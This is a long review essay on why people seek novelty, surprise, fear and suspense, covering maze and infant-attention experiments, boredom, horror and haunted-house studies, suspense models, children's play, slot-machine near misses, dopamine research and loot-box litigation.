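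An earlier experiment from the same laboratory helps to explain why people might seek novelty. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, gave 12 people a smaller maze with ten pictures, a goal and no randomness. Someone clicking at random would need about 10,000 actions to find the goal, but the participants needed 118 on average. The trap pictures came up often, so the rarest pictures were nearest the goal, and a preference for rare pictures led people towards it. Surprise instead affected how fast people learned. When the researchers secretly swapped two of the pictures, the unexpected results made people learn faster. In the paper's example of the difference, the empty space left by a fridge that you knew was going for repair is novel but not surprising.

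The same preference misleads people when the rare pictures are random. Xu and colleagues define the novelty of a picture as

novelty = −log [ (times seen + 1) / (all pictures seen + number of different pictures) ]

Suppose that a person in the larger maze spends half the time among the 50 random pictures and divides the other half equally among the eight ordinary ones. After 100 clicks, a typical random picture has come up once and a typical ordinary one about six times, so the random picture is 1.9 bits more novel. After 1,000 clicks the counts are 10 and about 62, and the difference is 2.5 bits. The difference never goes above 2.6 bits, but it doesn't shrink. A novelty seeker keeps preferring the random part long after there is nothing left to learn from it, because chance spreads the visits over so many pictures.

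A surprise seeker would also stay, since a click that leads to any of 50 pictures gives 5.6 bits of surprise every time. Modirshanechi and colleagues acknowledge that simulated seekers of surprise and information gain roughly reproduced several of the human patterns. They favored novelty because simulated novelty seekers came closest to people on 43 detailed statistics of behavior.

The case against information gain is weaker than the ranking suggests. The random part had 101 disks that each led at random to one of about 50 pictures. A learner that studied each disk separately would need thousands of clicks to learn them all, so it could also keep returning for a long time. A learner that noticed that all these disks behaved alike would lose interest much sooner. Some participants' drawings show that they noticed this, and it would be useful to know whether those people explored less.

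The winning model has around 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers describe it as more a summary of the data than a theory of what goes on in people's heads. They expect the result to hold against models that reward learning progress, which they group with information gain because both rewards vanish as experience accumulates. But they did not fit such a model, which matters because other experiments suggest that people do track their progress.

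### The learnable room

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues let people choose among four guessing games. In each game, players guessed what invented creatures liked to eat and then found out whether they were right. Three games had rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answers were random, so nobody could do better than chance for long.

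Ten and colleagues compared models of how people chose their next game. The best models combined the player's success rate with recent learning progress. People used their success rate to avoid games that were too easy. On its own, this habit would lead them to the random game, where the success rate never rises, much like an error seeker. Following learning progress counters the habit, because people make no progress on a game with no rule. One of the researchers was Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, whose curious robots chose activities in a similar way.

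Infants cannot report their progress in learning, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of events and used a simple statistical learner to calculate how predictable each event was. The infants were more likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising than when it was in between.

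This rules out a simple surprisal minimiser, which would prefer the most predictable sequence, and a simple surprisal seeker, which would prefer the least predictable. It does not show that infants follow learning progress, because a moderately predictable sequence can be pure chance, like tosses of a coin that usually lands heads. Infants might also look away from surprising events because they can't process them quickly enough. Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020), in *Infants Tailor Their Attention to Maximize Learning*, came closer to a direct test by calculating how much each event should teach the infant. Eight-month-olds were more likely to look away when there was less to learn. This is evidence that infants follow information gain, which usually rises and falls with learning progress in tasks like this.

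### Boredom as the reason to leave

Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, answer the dark-room problem with the everyday explanation that people leave an empty room because they are bored. They think people have a range of mental engagement that suits them, and that boredom is the unpleasant feeling of having left it. In their account, the prediction error that matters is the gap between the engagement people expect and the engagement they get, together with how fast this gap is changing. A monotonous room becomes boring because it offers less and less to engage with. Endless randomness is boring too, as in Schmidhuber's theory, because nobody can extract anything meaningful from it.

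In one experiment, two groups spent time alone with their thoughts, one in an empty room and the other in a room with things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle. The second group was not allowed to touch these things. They were more bored than the people in the empty room, although they had more to look at. This suggests that boredom doesn't depend only on how little information is available. The puzzle may have raised people's expectations of what they could be doing, or reminded them of what they were missing.

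But expected engagement is another expectation about oneself, like "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms", so Sun and Firestone's objection applies. If we infer the expected level from the fact that someone got bored, the explanation is empty. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest avoiding this by first changing people's expectations and then giving them tasks that vary in how repetitive they are. If the same dull task bores people less when they expected it to be dull, the theory will have passed a test it could have failed.

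The 2024 review *Boredom and curiosity* argues that boredom, like hunger, pushes people away from places with little information, while curiosity, like appetite, draws them to a particular source. The distinction is useful for the shock study because both motives would lead people to press the same button. Other experiments have found that people shock themselves more when made bored than when made sad, which suggests that boredom adds something beyond feeling bad. In Eder and colleagues' first experiment, people who reported more boredom pressed the buttons more often, but not in the other three.

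Boredom does not obviously explain the maze results. If randomness eventually becomes boring, the 2-franc group should have spent less time on it with each round, but they did not. They were hoping for a better prize, though, which can keep people at a dull task for a long time. The 4-franc group is a cleaner test, but nobody asked them how bored they were.

### Progress in one task and noise in another

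People in all of these experiments left empty rooms, or at least looked for something to do in them, so none of the results support the view that people simply minimise surprise. It is harder to explain why people track learning progress when they choose between guessing games but keep returning to random pictures in a maze.

In the guessing games, people made a prediction each time and found out at once whether it was right, so they could easily notice that they weren't improving. In the maze, they clicked without predicting anything and got no score. To realise that they couldn't make progress, they would have had to keep their own record of failed predictions, which is much harder than judging how familiar a picture looks.

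The random guessing game also loses its novelty quickly because it is a single game, so someone who likes novelty has no special reason to go back to it. The maze stays novel for longer because its random outcomes are spread over 50 different pictures. People could therefore be using both signals in both tasks, relying more on learning progress when feedback makes it visible and more on novelty when it doesn't. The maze also offers the hope of a hidden prize, which the guessing games lack.

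This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. Two changes to the maze would test it. Researchers could ask people to guess the next picture before each click and show them how often they were right. If people track progress when they can see it, they should now lose interest in the random part. Researchers could also reduce the number of random pictures from 50 to two. The next picture would still be unpredictable, so people drawn by surprise would keep coming back, but people drawn by novelty would soon lose interest because they had seen both pictures many times.

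## Recreational fear, suspense and play

An agent whose only goal was to keep its prediction errors small would not seek out fear, suspense or needless difficulty, but people do. They pay to be frightened in haunted houses and stay up late to see who wins a match between teams they don't support. Children make simple errands difficult for fun. The people who kept clicking through random pictures may have hoped for a hidden prize, but that hope doesn't explain why people visit haunted houses, since they leave with nothing of obvious use.

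### Three traps and a room full of puzzles

*A nice surprise?* (Clark, 2017) divides the dark-room objection into three traps. In the Death Trap, an error minimiser finds a dark corner and starves there. In the Boredom Trap, it stays alive but seeks out only what it already expects. In the Merely Modest Exploration Trap, it explores just enough to reduce its long-term uncertainty, which leaves much of art, play and entertainment unexplained. Clark considers the third trap the hardest to escape.

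Clark thinks that changing what the agent wants, for example by rewarding it for learning progress, cannot solve the problem in general. He argues that for any goal stated purely in terms of information, we can imagine surroundings that satisfy it endlessly and pointlessly. An agent that wanted more and more successful predictions could spend its life arranging coloured tiles into ever larger patterns and learning each one. An agent that wanted falling error could sit in a dark room with a monitor that supplied simple puzzles for ever, each just hard enough to allow steady improvement. This agent would not need to forget anything or tamper with its reward, because every puzzle would be new.

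According to Clark, people mostly avoid such rooms because they live in "designer worlds" that they keep changing. A pianist learns to predict complex melodies, but other musicians keep writing new ones, so there is always more prediction error left to reduce. He mentions addiction and obsessive behaviour as the closest people come to getting stuck.

This explains why there is always something new to see, but not why people seek it out. Clark suggests that people who grow up among art and science learn to value situations that open up many further possibilities. But somebody had to enjoy novelty before an artistic tradition could teach others to enjoy it. A modest taste for exploration could have started the process, with each new invention encouraging more exploration. If so, history explains most of what people find interesting, as Clark accepts, and error minimisation explains only the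 mechanism by which they come to find it interesting.

### A haunted house with heart monitors

*Playing With Fear* (Andersen, Schjoedt and colleagues, 2020) reports a field study of 110 volunteers, aged 12 to 57, who visited Dystopia, a haunted house in Denmark. The house had 50 rooms, according to Cosmos, and The Psychologist explains that actors play the frightening characters. Visitors wore heart-rate monitors, and cameras filmed them at the most frightening points. Afterwards, they rated how frightening and how enjoyable each encounter had been.

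Enjoyment rose with fear up to a point and then fell. Fear rose linearly with large-scale fluctuations in heart rate, whereas enjoyment was greatest at a moderate level of small-scale fluctuations. Andersen and colleagues concluded that enjoyment is associated with arousal that is "just right".

The study has the advantage of using real fear, which is hard to produce ethically in a laboratory. But all the participants had chosen to visit a haunted house, so it shows little about people who would hate one. The visitors also rated their fear and enjoyment afterwards, when having had a good time may have changed how frightened they remembered being.

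More importantly for error minimisation, the study measured fear, which is different from prediction error. A man with a chainsaw can be terrifying even if you know which door he is behind, while a bunch of flowers behind the same door would surprise you without frightening you. Other theories also predict an inverted U. *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film* describes a simpler one, in which fear raises arousal and people enjoy the arousal if they judge it to be desirable. Too little fear would then be dull and too much would be unwelcome, regardless of the visitors' prediction errors.

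Another study at Dystopia comes closer to measuring a prediction error. Researchers from Aarhus University asked people in the queue what they expected to feel, to find out whether those who find uncertainty hard to tolerate expect a worse time than they end up having. These errors are about people's own feelings, though, not what is in the next room.

### Horror as falling error

Miller, White and Scrivner (2024), in *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, explain the appeal of horror films by how fast viewers reduce prediction error. On their account, people feel good when they reduce error faster than they expected to, and bad when they reduce it more slowly. They call such agents "slope-chasers". Error falls fastest at the edge of what someone can predict, where uncertainty is high but the person can still resolve it.

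Horror films are designed to provide such slopes. Their monsters have the teeth, claws and stealth of the animals that hunted our ancestors, so the viewer's brain treats prediction errors about them as important. Even a chainsaw, though an impractical weapon, has sharp teeth and roars. During the build-up to a jump scare, viewers expect something to happen but don't know when, and sometimes nothing does. Miller and colleagues compare this with the way games of chance keep gamblers aroused. Familiar conventions, such as the resourceful young woman who outlives everyone else, keep the rest of the film predictable enough to follow.

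Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scene raises the viewer's error from 0 to 3 and then brings it back to 0. If feeling good depends on doing better than expected, then at each step

feeling = actual fall in error − expected fall in error

A viewer who foresaw both steps feels nothing, while one who foresaw the rise but expected a fall of only 1 is better off by 2. Pleasure therefore depends on the film relieving more error than the viewer expected. If "expected" means an accurate forecast, pleasant surprises and disappointments cancel out over many films, and an experienced fan should get no net enjoyment from horror.

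*Mastering uncertainty*, a 2022 paper on video games by Deterding, Andersen and colleagues (including Miller), avoids this result by comparing how fast error falls with the rate the person is used to. A frightening film is then more enjoyable than a quiet afternoon, even if the viewer knows in advance that it will be. The drawback is what they call a "hedonic treadmill", on which steady progress gradually stops being enjoyable and the person needs error to fall faster. The treadmill fits the observation by Miller and colleagues that veteran fans like films that break the rules, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want to see a favourite film for the tenth time.

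### Learning, control and safety

Miller and colleagues think that viewers can also learn from horror about dangerous situations, at little risk, and about how their own fear rises and subsides. In 2020 the pandemic film *Contagion*, then nine years old, became one of the ten most rented films. Scrivner and others found that people who had seen more horror films reported greater psychological resilience early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The films may have taught them to cope, or resilient people may be more willing to watch horror films.

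Control could also explain why some anxious people are especially fond of horror. Miller and colleagues suggest that anxiety involves uncertainty about one's own body, so that the heart races for no clear reason. A horror film gives the racing heart an obvious cause, and the viewer can pause the film or watch through their fingers. They compare this with a theory that restricting food gives people with anorexia a sense of control over their bodies by making hunger signals stronger and more predictable. In both cases, people would be producing a strong sensation to reduce their uncertainty about weaker ones. But *Surfing uncertainty with screams* presents a theory without new data, and people could also use horror as a distraction from their worries.

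Safety seems necessary, since few people would enjoy meeting a real murderer, but horror isn't entirely safe. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of the research, describes an analysis of 530 papers in which students wrote about their experiences of horror films. About 46% reported disturbed sleep afterwards and 75% reported anxiety, so for these students the prediction error outlasted the film.

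The review also describes one of the earliest experiments on suspense, which varied how suspenseful a programme was and whether its ending resolved the story. People liked suspenseful programmes better when the ending resolved them, but they still liked suspense, to a smaller extent, when nothing was resolved. If a fall in prediction error were the only source of enjoyment, suspenseful programmes without a resolution should have disappointed them. Part of the pleasure therefore seems to come before the error falls.

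### Suspense as a belief about to move

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, offer a model of that part. They are economists, and they wanted to explain why people seek information that they cannot use. Their spectator has a belief, such as one team's chance of winning, and updates it by Bayes's rule as the match goes on. Suspense is greater when the next belief has a higher variance. Surprise is greater when the current belief is further from the last one. Suspense therefore comes before an event and surprise after it. (Surprise in this sense is a change of belief, so it is closer to information gain than to surprisal.)

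Taking the square root of the variance gives suspense in percentage points and doesn't change which moments are more suspenseful:

suspense = √ Σ P(next belief) × (next belief − current belief)²

The table applies this to three points in a match.

| Chance of winning now | Chance after the next point | Suspense | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% or 60%, equally likely | 10 points | 10 points |
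| 50% | 10% or 90%, equally likely | 40 points | 40 points |
| 90% | 95% nine times in ten, otherwise 45% | 15 points | 5 or 45 points |

In the first two rows, the spectator is equally unsure who will win, but the second point is four times as suspenseful (16 times, measured by the variance). To feel suspense, the spectator must therefore be unsure of the result and also expect to learn something about it soon. Suspense and surprise can also differ, as in the third row, where the point is fairly suspenseful but usually brings little surprise.

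Suspense is closely related to the expected information gain that curious agents seek. The first point would give the spectator 0.03 bits on average and the second 0.53 bits. Like information gain, suspense is limited. For a spectator who will eventually learn the result, the expected variances of the changes in belief over the whole match add up to p(1 − p), where p is one side's chance of winning at the start. That is 0.25 for an even match, however the match unfolds. Ely told Dubner, in *How to Create Suspense*, that entertainers economise on "a scarce resource, which is the ability to change someone's beliefs".

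Spreading the variance evenly gives the most total suspense if each extra bit of variance adds less to the spectator's enjoyment, as it does when enjoyment is the square root of variance. For example, a four-chapter mystery novel that starts with a 50% chance that the accused is guilty should have a suspense of 25 points in each chapter. The following plot achieves this.

| Chapter | Stronger belief at the start | Chance of a twist | How far a twist moves the belief |
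|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (50%) | – | – |
| 2 | 75% | 15% | 60 points |
| 3 | 85% | 9% | 79 points |
| 4 | 93% | 7% | 93 points |

A passage from the paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *An economic model of the mystery novel, and are sports suspense-optimal?* (2015), describes the same pattern, in which twists become less likely but more dramatic as the book goes on. It adds that most existing sports rules cannot maximize suspense. One reason is that an early lead can remove most of the uncertainty about the result, as when a football team is three goals ahead at half-time.

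The model also has a noisy television problem. Before every toss of a fair coin, the chance of heads is 50%, and afterwards it is 0% or 100%. Each toss therefore has 50 points of suspense, more than any point in the table, and the suspense never runs out because the result of each new toss is uncertain. The agent that kept shuffling cards to look at them earned its reward in the same way. People lose interest in coin tosses unless something depends on the result, so suspense must also depend on how much they care, which the variance doesn't measure.

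The model also ignores whether news is good or bad. A 10% chance of winning a prize and a 10% chance of having a disease have the same variance, so the model predicts that people will be equally eager to learn the outcome of each. But the people who paid to avoid the herpes test also paid to hear early about a large lottery prize.

### Testing the model on cards and football

*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested the definition with a task based on blackjack, designed to produce many patterns of suspense. People's responses supported the model. The researchers also compared it with simpler rules taken partly from studies of stories. In *Modeling dynamics of suspense and surprise*, Li, Bramley and Gureckis used a card game and videos of real volleyball matches. They noted that beliefs depend on background information, such as what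 viewers think of the teams, as well as on the play. The same footage should therefore be more suspenseful for some viewers than for others, much as Friston's dark room is surprising only for some animals.

These experiments vary uncertainty directly, which the haunted-house study did not. But finding a game suspenseful is not the same as enjoying it, since waiting for a medical result is suspenseful too. Television audience figures are better evidence of what people want to watch, because viewers can switch off. In *Unscripted drama*, Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019) analysed nearly 50,000 minute-by-minute observations of audience size for English Premier League football. Suspense and surprise both helped to explain how many people were watching.

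A third quantity, which they call shock, did too. It is the difference between the chances before the match and the chances now. If a favourite's chance of winning falls from 80% to 40% in four equal steps, each step is a surprise of only 10 points, but the shock at the end is 40 points. Viewers seem to remember what they expected at the start, whereas surprise in Ely and colleagues' model is measured only from the previous step. The figures don't measure what each viewer believed or felt, and people may also tune in because friends tell them that an upset is under way.

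### Making things harder on purpose

Players may create uncertainty instead of finding it as spectators do. Marc Malmdorf Andersen, who led the haunted-house study, and Miller helped develop a theory of play in which people who are free from other demands seek out or set up surprising situations to enjoy resolving them. Big Think describes the idea as building slopes instead of only chasing them. Deterding and colleagues likewise conclude that agents that care only about reducing error will look for error and "even sometimes deliberately create it".

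People who seek out fear or suspense would be creating prediction errors deliberately, which is rewarding overall only if a rise in error is less unpleasant than an equal fall is pleasant. If each unit of rise subtracts c from the reward and each unit of fall adds 1, going from 0 to 3 and back gives a net reward of 3(1 − c), which is positive only if c is below 1. Safety may lower c. A strange noise is much less unpleasant in a theatre than in a dark alley, although the uncertainty may be the same. If safety does lower c, people would enjoy the falling error only where they feel safe enough not to mind the rise much. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why theories of play include freedom from pressing demands as a condition.

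*Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) provides the best evidence that people make things harder for themselves. In its first experiment, four- and five-year-olds saw needlessly inefficient actions and inferred that the person was playing. In the other experiments, the children had to fetch things or search for them. They made these tasks needlessly hard when they were playing, even though they knew the easier way and used it when they just had a job to do. An earlier summary of the work, *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search* (Chu and Schulz, 2020), contrasts this with the view that children's play is a rational response to effort, rewards and expected information.

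These experiments show children taking on needless effort, which does not necessarily involve prediction error. A child who hops home on one leg knows that she will get there and that it will take longer, so she may be no more uncertain than if she had walked. Deterding and colleagues would still count an error here, because predictive processing treats any unmet goal as one. By that definition, deciding to make a cup of tea also creates an error, and "manufactured error" would apply to everything people do on purpose. A more useful test would offer children two games that take the same effort, one they are sure to win and one they might lose. If children create errors for the pleasure of reducing them, they should prefer the second game.

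Studies of adult games suggest that people often do like uncertain success, although the reason is disputed. Deterding and colleagues discuss a theory by the psychologist John Atkinson, in which success at a hard task brings more pride. If p is the chance of success, the motive to try is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

The chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, and 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%. This product is also the variance in Ely and colleagues' model when a single attempt decides the outcome. If a player prefers evenly matched opponents, we therefore cannot tell from that preference alone whether they are seeking pride or suspense.

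Two kinds of video game fit neither explanation. In "idle" games, players click to collect resources, then buy items that collect more for them, and can hardly fail. In "Soulslike" games, even skilled players die again and again. Both kinds are very popular, which Deterding and colleagues explain by changes in the rate of progress. An idle game's income keeps accelerating, and in a Soulslike game a long run of failures makes the eventual success much better than expected.

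The error-reduction theory covers games nobody can lose, games most people lose and everything in between, but it can still be tested. It predicts that an idle game with a constant income will bore players sooner than one whose income accelerates, even if both pay out the same total. Theories based on feeling competent give no clear reason to expect this. The comparison would also separate error reduction from learning, because a player who watches the numbers grow faster learns almost nothing about the game.

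## Gambling machines, loot boxes and feeds

A slot machine takes more money than it returns, and playing it can teach only the odds. It therefore resembles a noisy television that charges for every new picture. Some researchers call the absorbed state of its heaviest users *dark flow*. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* reports more than 22,000 slot machines in Ontario.

The comparison is incomplete because surprisal alone doesn't explain gambling. If a machine pays out on one play in ten, each play has an average surprisal of 0.47 bits, while a fair coin toss has 1 bit and is free. Someone who sought only surprisal would toss coins instead. Gamblers choose the machine, so the money, or the way the machine delivers it, must matter too.

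### Rewards at unpredictable intervals

Slot machines pay on a variable-ratio schedule, in which a reward follows an unpredictable number of responses. On a fixed-ratio schedule, every tenth press of a lever might be rewarded. An animal can learn to expect that reward, and the reward's surprisal then falls to zero. If each press is instead rewarded with a probability of 1/10, the average number of presses per reward is the same, but the animal can never learn to predict the outcome of the next press.

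It is also hard to notice that such a machine has stopped paying. On the fixed schedule, ten unpaid presses in a row show that it has stopped. On the variable one, a player who starts out thinking the machine is equally likely to be working or to have stopped paying needs 28 losses in a row to be 95% sure it has stopped.

### Dopamine and the coin toss

Dopamine neurons fire in short bursts when a reward is better than expected. The bursts seem to signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the one it predicted. This is narrower than prediction error in general, because an unexpected picture with no value to the animal need not produce a reward prediction error.

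In 2003 Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz reported a second, slower signal. They showed two monkeys pictures for two seconds each. Each picture indicated a different probability, from 0 to 100%, that the monkey would then get syrup. As expected, the bursts were larger when the syrup was less likely. But the neurons' activity also rose gradually while the monkeys waited. The rise was greatest when the probability was 50%, smaller at 25% and 75%, and absent at 0 and 100%. At 50%, 29% of 188 neurons showed a significant increase, compared with 9% when the syrup was certain.

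The researchers suggested that this extra dopamine might help make gambling rewarding. An animal in the wild can often find out what predicts an uncertain reward, so a taste for uncertainty would help it learn. In a casino the probabilities are fixed and there is nothing useful to find out. Schmidhuber gave much the same account of his 1990 agent, which he designed on the assumption that its errors would shrink with practice.

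Two other results from the same experiment count against explaining this activity as a simple noisy-television effect. The neurons' activity did not rise when the uncertain event was another picture instead of syrup, and it rose further when the monkeys had more syrup to win or lose. The neurons responded to uncertainty about something the monkeys wanted, and television static offers nothing they want.

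Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, doubted that the slow rise measured uncertainty at all. Dopamine neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest, so they can speed up a great deal but can hardly slow down. Good surprises raised their firing by about 270%, and bad ones lowered it by only about 55%. Suppose a reward worth 1 arrives with probability p and the neurons show bad surprises at a fraction d of their true size. The average response when the reward is due is then

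p(1 − p) − d(1 − p)p = (1 − d) × p(1 − p)

With d at 1/6, the average is 0.21 for a coin toss, 0.16 when the probability is 25% or 75%, and zero when the outcome is certain. The average therefore looks like a signal of uncertainty, although each neuron signals only ordinary prediction errors.

After each trial, the monkey slightly changes what it expects just before the syrup is due, and on later trials those changes appear as small errors at earlier and earlier moments. In a single trial, the signal would go up and down irregularly, and the smooth, gradual rise would emerge only when researchers average many trials. Niv and colleagues point out that the rise was small or negligible when the picture disappeared some time before the syrup was due, although the monkeys should then have been less certain about the timing. They add that the rise could not make an animal choose the gamble, because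 it comes after the choice and does not change the response to the picture that announces the gamble.

Later work has supplied other explanations. Dopamine also rises gradually when animals are about to act or reach a reward, and *Tamping Ramping* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2015) offers three accounts of this, one of which involves uncertainty about when the animal will act. *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release* found that, in rats, making food 50% likely instead of certain did not significantly change the sustained rise in dopamine release. The rise disappeared when the rats had to press the lever at the start of the cue instead of at its end, which suggests that it reflected preparation for the press. This experiment measured dopamine release in rats pressing levers, while the earlier one measured the firing of neurons in monkeys waiting for syrup, so the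 comparison is imperfect. Still, the finding that uncertainty itself raises dopamine is much less secure than its frequent use in explanations of gambling implies.

### Near misses and disguised losses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two jackpot symbols in line and a third one place away. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, found that near misses were more arousing, motivating and frustrating than ordinary losses. In 10 of 11 studies, near misses coincided with large skin-conductance responses, in which sweating briefly makes the skin conduct electricity better.

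A near miss in darts is a sign that your aim is improving. On a slot machine it has no bearing on the next spin, but even a fair machine produces more near misses than jackpots. If three reels each have 20 positions and one jackpot symbol, all three symbols will line up once in 8,000 spins on average, while two will line up and the third will stop one position away six times. A player who treats these near misses as signs of getting closer will therefore see about six of them for every jackpot.

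A loss disguised as a win is a payout smaller than the bet. In the review's example, a player bets 75 credits and gets 30 back, and the machine plays much the same sounds and animations as for a real win. These outcomes occur on machines that let the player bet on many lines at once, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each line independently pays nine times its stake with probability 1/10. (On real machines, the lines share symbols and the prizes vary.) A player can bet 20 cents on one line or 1 cent on each of 20 lines.

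| | One line | Twenty lines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing back | 90% | 12% |
| Something back, but less than the bet | 0% | 56% |
| More than the bet back | 10% | 32% |
| Average payout | 18 cents | 18 cents |
| Standard deviation of the payout | 54 cents | 12 cents |
| Average surprisal of the outcome | 0.47 bits | 2.40 bits |

With twenty lines, the machine signals a win on 88% of spins, although the player comes out ahead on only 32%. The choice of how many lines to play also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Players who enjoy not knowing how much money they will win should prefer one line, where the payout varies more, while those who want many different outcomes should prefer twenty. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* reports that players tend to bet on as many lines as they can and then get more disguised losses than wins.

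In an experiment in the same paper, novices' skin responses to disguised losses also matched their responses to wins, and both were larger than their responses to ordinary losses. *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) showed that the machine's sounds contribute to this effect. Participants played a realistic simulator in which disguised losses came with either the usual positive sound or a negative one. With the negative sound, their pauses before the next spin were more like those after a loss. In some conditions they also gave lower estimates of how often they had won. Because the researchers changed only the sound, this is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of people who play different machines.

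At an average loss of 2 cents a spin, a slot machine player loses $12 an hour at ten spins a minute and $24 at twenty. The faster player also gets twice as many surprises, near misses and celebrations, and has less time between spins to work out whether the last one made or lost money. A lottery is just as random, but it may produce only one result a week, while a slot machine can produce hundreds in an evening.

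### The slot machine zone

Some players describe a trance they call the "slot machine zone". Kruger and colleagues write in *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* that these players want to be alone to enter it, and that problem gamblers in the zone report pleasure and an extreme narrowing of attention. The state resembles flow, the effortless absorption that climbers and chess players describe. Mike Dixon and others call it dark flow because people may spend more time or money than they planned.

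The idea that gamblers use dark flow to escape is older than the term. *Investigating Flow State and Cardiac Pre-ejection Period During Electronic Gaming Machine Use* traces it to a proposal from the 1980s that gambling produces a pleasant trance in which people are less aware of themselves. Kruger and colleagues, who studied dark flow, mind-wandering and mood on single-line and multi-line machines, likewise suggest that dark flow may relieve anxiety or depression. According to *The Relative Accuracy of Different Methods for Measuring Mind Wandering Subtypes*, they recruited 110 people, with an average age of 60, at an Ontario casino. The setting matters because students playing a simulator for course credit may have little to escape from.

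### Why people keep playing

This behaviour has three possible explanations in terms of prediction error. Players may pursue error for its own sake, as an agent does in front of a noisy television. They may mistake random outcomes for a pattern they can learn, and so feel they are making progress. Or they may want a predictable routine that shuts out everything else, which would make the machine a kind of dark room.

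Most of the evidence that people pursue prediction error comes from measurements of arousal and dopamine. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* cites casino research in which problem gamblers were much more aroused than others. It also reports that skin responses grow with the size of a win. But large wins are rare as well as valuable, so these responses don't show whether players react to the surprise or to the money.

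*The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* studied people with gambling disorder as they chose cards from decks, some better bets than others. Dopamine release was greatest in people who picked the good decks a middling share of the time, and lower in those who picked them nearly always or hardly ever. The paper relates this to the uncertainty of the reward, which is also greatest when the chance of winning is middling. However, the share of good choices measures how each person chose, not how likely each card was to win. Someone who divides their choices evenly may be undecided or may not yet understand the game, and either could be associated with a difference in dopamine.

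Near misses are the obvious evidence for an illusion of progress. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a review, describes how such an illusion might arise in the brain. Dopamine responses to a reward normally fade once an animal has learned to predict it. If the reward cannot be predicted, the responses continue, and the brain may treat this as a sign that learning is unfinished. The player would then be mistaking uncertainty that cannot be reduced for uncertainty that more learning would reduce.

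Chance also produces apparent trends, as it would for a robot arm that measured its progress at guessing coin tosses. A gambler can easily mistake these trends for signs that the machine is warming up or that their skill is improving. Fiorillo and his colleagues objected to explanations of this type because most gamblers know the odds are against them. That is a good objection to the claim that gamblers expect a profit, but it is weaker here, since someone can accept that they will lose in the long run and still think they can tell when the machine is about to pay out.

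Disguised losses are weaker evidence for this illusion than they look, because a player who counts them as wins is wrong about how often the machine pays but need not believe that its behaviour can be learned. In the review of near misses, problem gamblers showed more activity than others in brain areas involved in regulating emotion. This suggests that near misses affect them more strongly, but it doesn't show that they have drawn any conclusion about the next spin. Showing players how well they predict each spin, the same test that would suit the maze of random pictures, should weaken the illusion but would make little difference to people who want excitement or escape.

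The evidence that people gamble to escape comes from what gamblers, including problem gamblers, say about their own experience, and from the link between flow and low mood. Escape also fits players' preference for betting on many lines. Betting on twenty lines cut the variation in the payout by more than three quarters, so players lose money more steadily and the same budget lasts longer. The symbols keep changing, but the player stays in the same seat pressing the same button, and no spin requires a decision about anything else in their life. In predictive processing terms, a player whose attention has narrowed gives little precision to errors from outside the game, such as an unpaid bill.

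This account doesn't easily explain why people gamble to shut out the world when many predictable activities would do it for less money. Perhaps only a game with money at stake holds the attention of someone who is worrying. If so, the machine has to be a noisy television in order to work as a dark room. I think this combination is a more plausible explanation for long sessions than the pursuit of error alone, which fits neither the monkeys' indifference to pictures nor the choice of smaller swings in money. But the self-reports don't establish whether low mood leads people to seek the trance or heavy losses cause the low mood.

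### Loot boxes

A loot box is a container in a video game that gives the player a random item, often in return for money. According to Mondaq's *New York Targets Valve's Loot Boxes As Illegal Gambling*, a key to open one in *Counter-Strike* costs $2.49, and the rarest kind of item in one box has a probability of about 0.26%. On average, a player would have to open 385 boxes, spending about $960, to get an item of that kind. After opening that many, 37% of players would still not have one.

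New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the game's maker, Valve, in February 2026. She alleges that its loot boxes are illegal gambling and that they use near-miss animations, variable-ratio rewards and a spinning wheel like a slot machine's. She also cites research that links loot boxes to problem gambling, particularly among adolescents. A link in survey data could arise because loot boxes lead people to gamble, because gamblers are keener on loot boxes, or because impulsive people do more of both. The slot machine experiments with sounds can separate cause from effect because researchers decided who heard what, but they can't show that the same effects occur in a game where the prize is a decorated virtual rifle.

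Courts apply a different test, because US gambling laws generally require payment, chance and a prize, according to Mondaq's *New York And Washington Take On The Final Boss Of Loot Boxes*. If players can't sell or transfer an item, a company can argue that there is no prize, even though the uncertainty on the screen is the same as for an item they can sell. James argues that Valve's items count as prizes because players sell them for money.

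The decisions so far point in different directions:

- A US federal court in 2023 dismissed a case against the maker of *Clash Royale*, partly because the players had received the boxes they paid for.
- Austria's Supreme Court rejected a player's claim for nearly €20,000 that he had spent on a football game, as PressGiochi's *Austria, Corte Suprema* (2026) reported in January. It considered the game as a whole, in which skill matters, and held that he had not proved that chance mainly decided the results.
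- Blizzard, the maker of *Overwatch* and *Hearthstone*, has to pay over loot boxes that count as gambling for minors, according to PC Games' *Lootboxen sind Glücksspiel, und deshalb muss Blizzard zahlen* (2026) in June.

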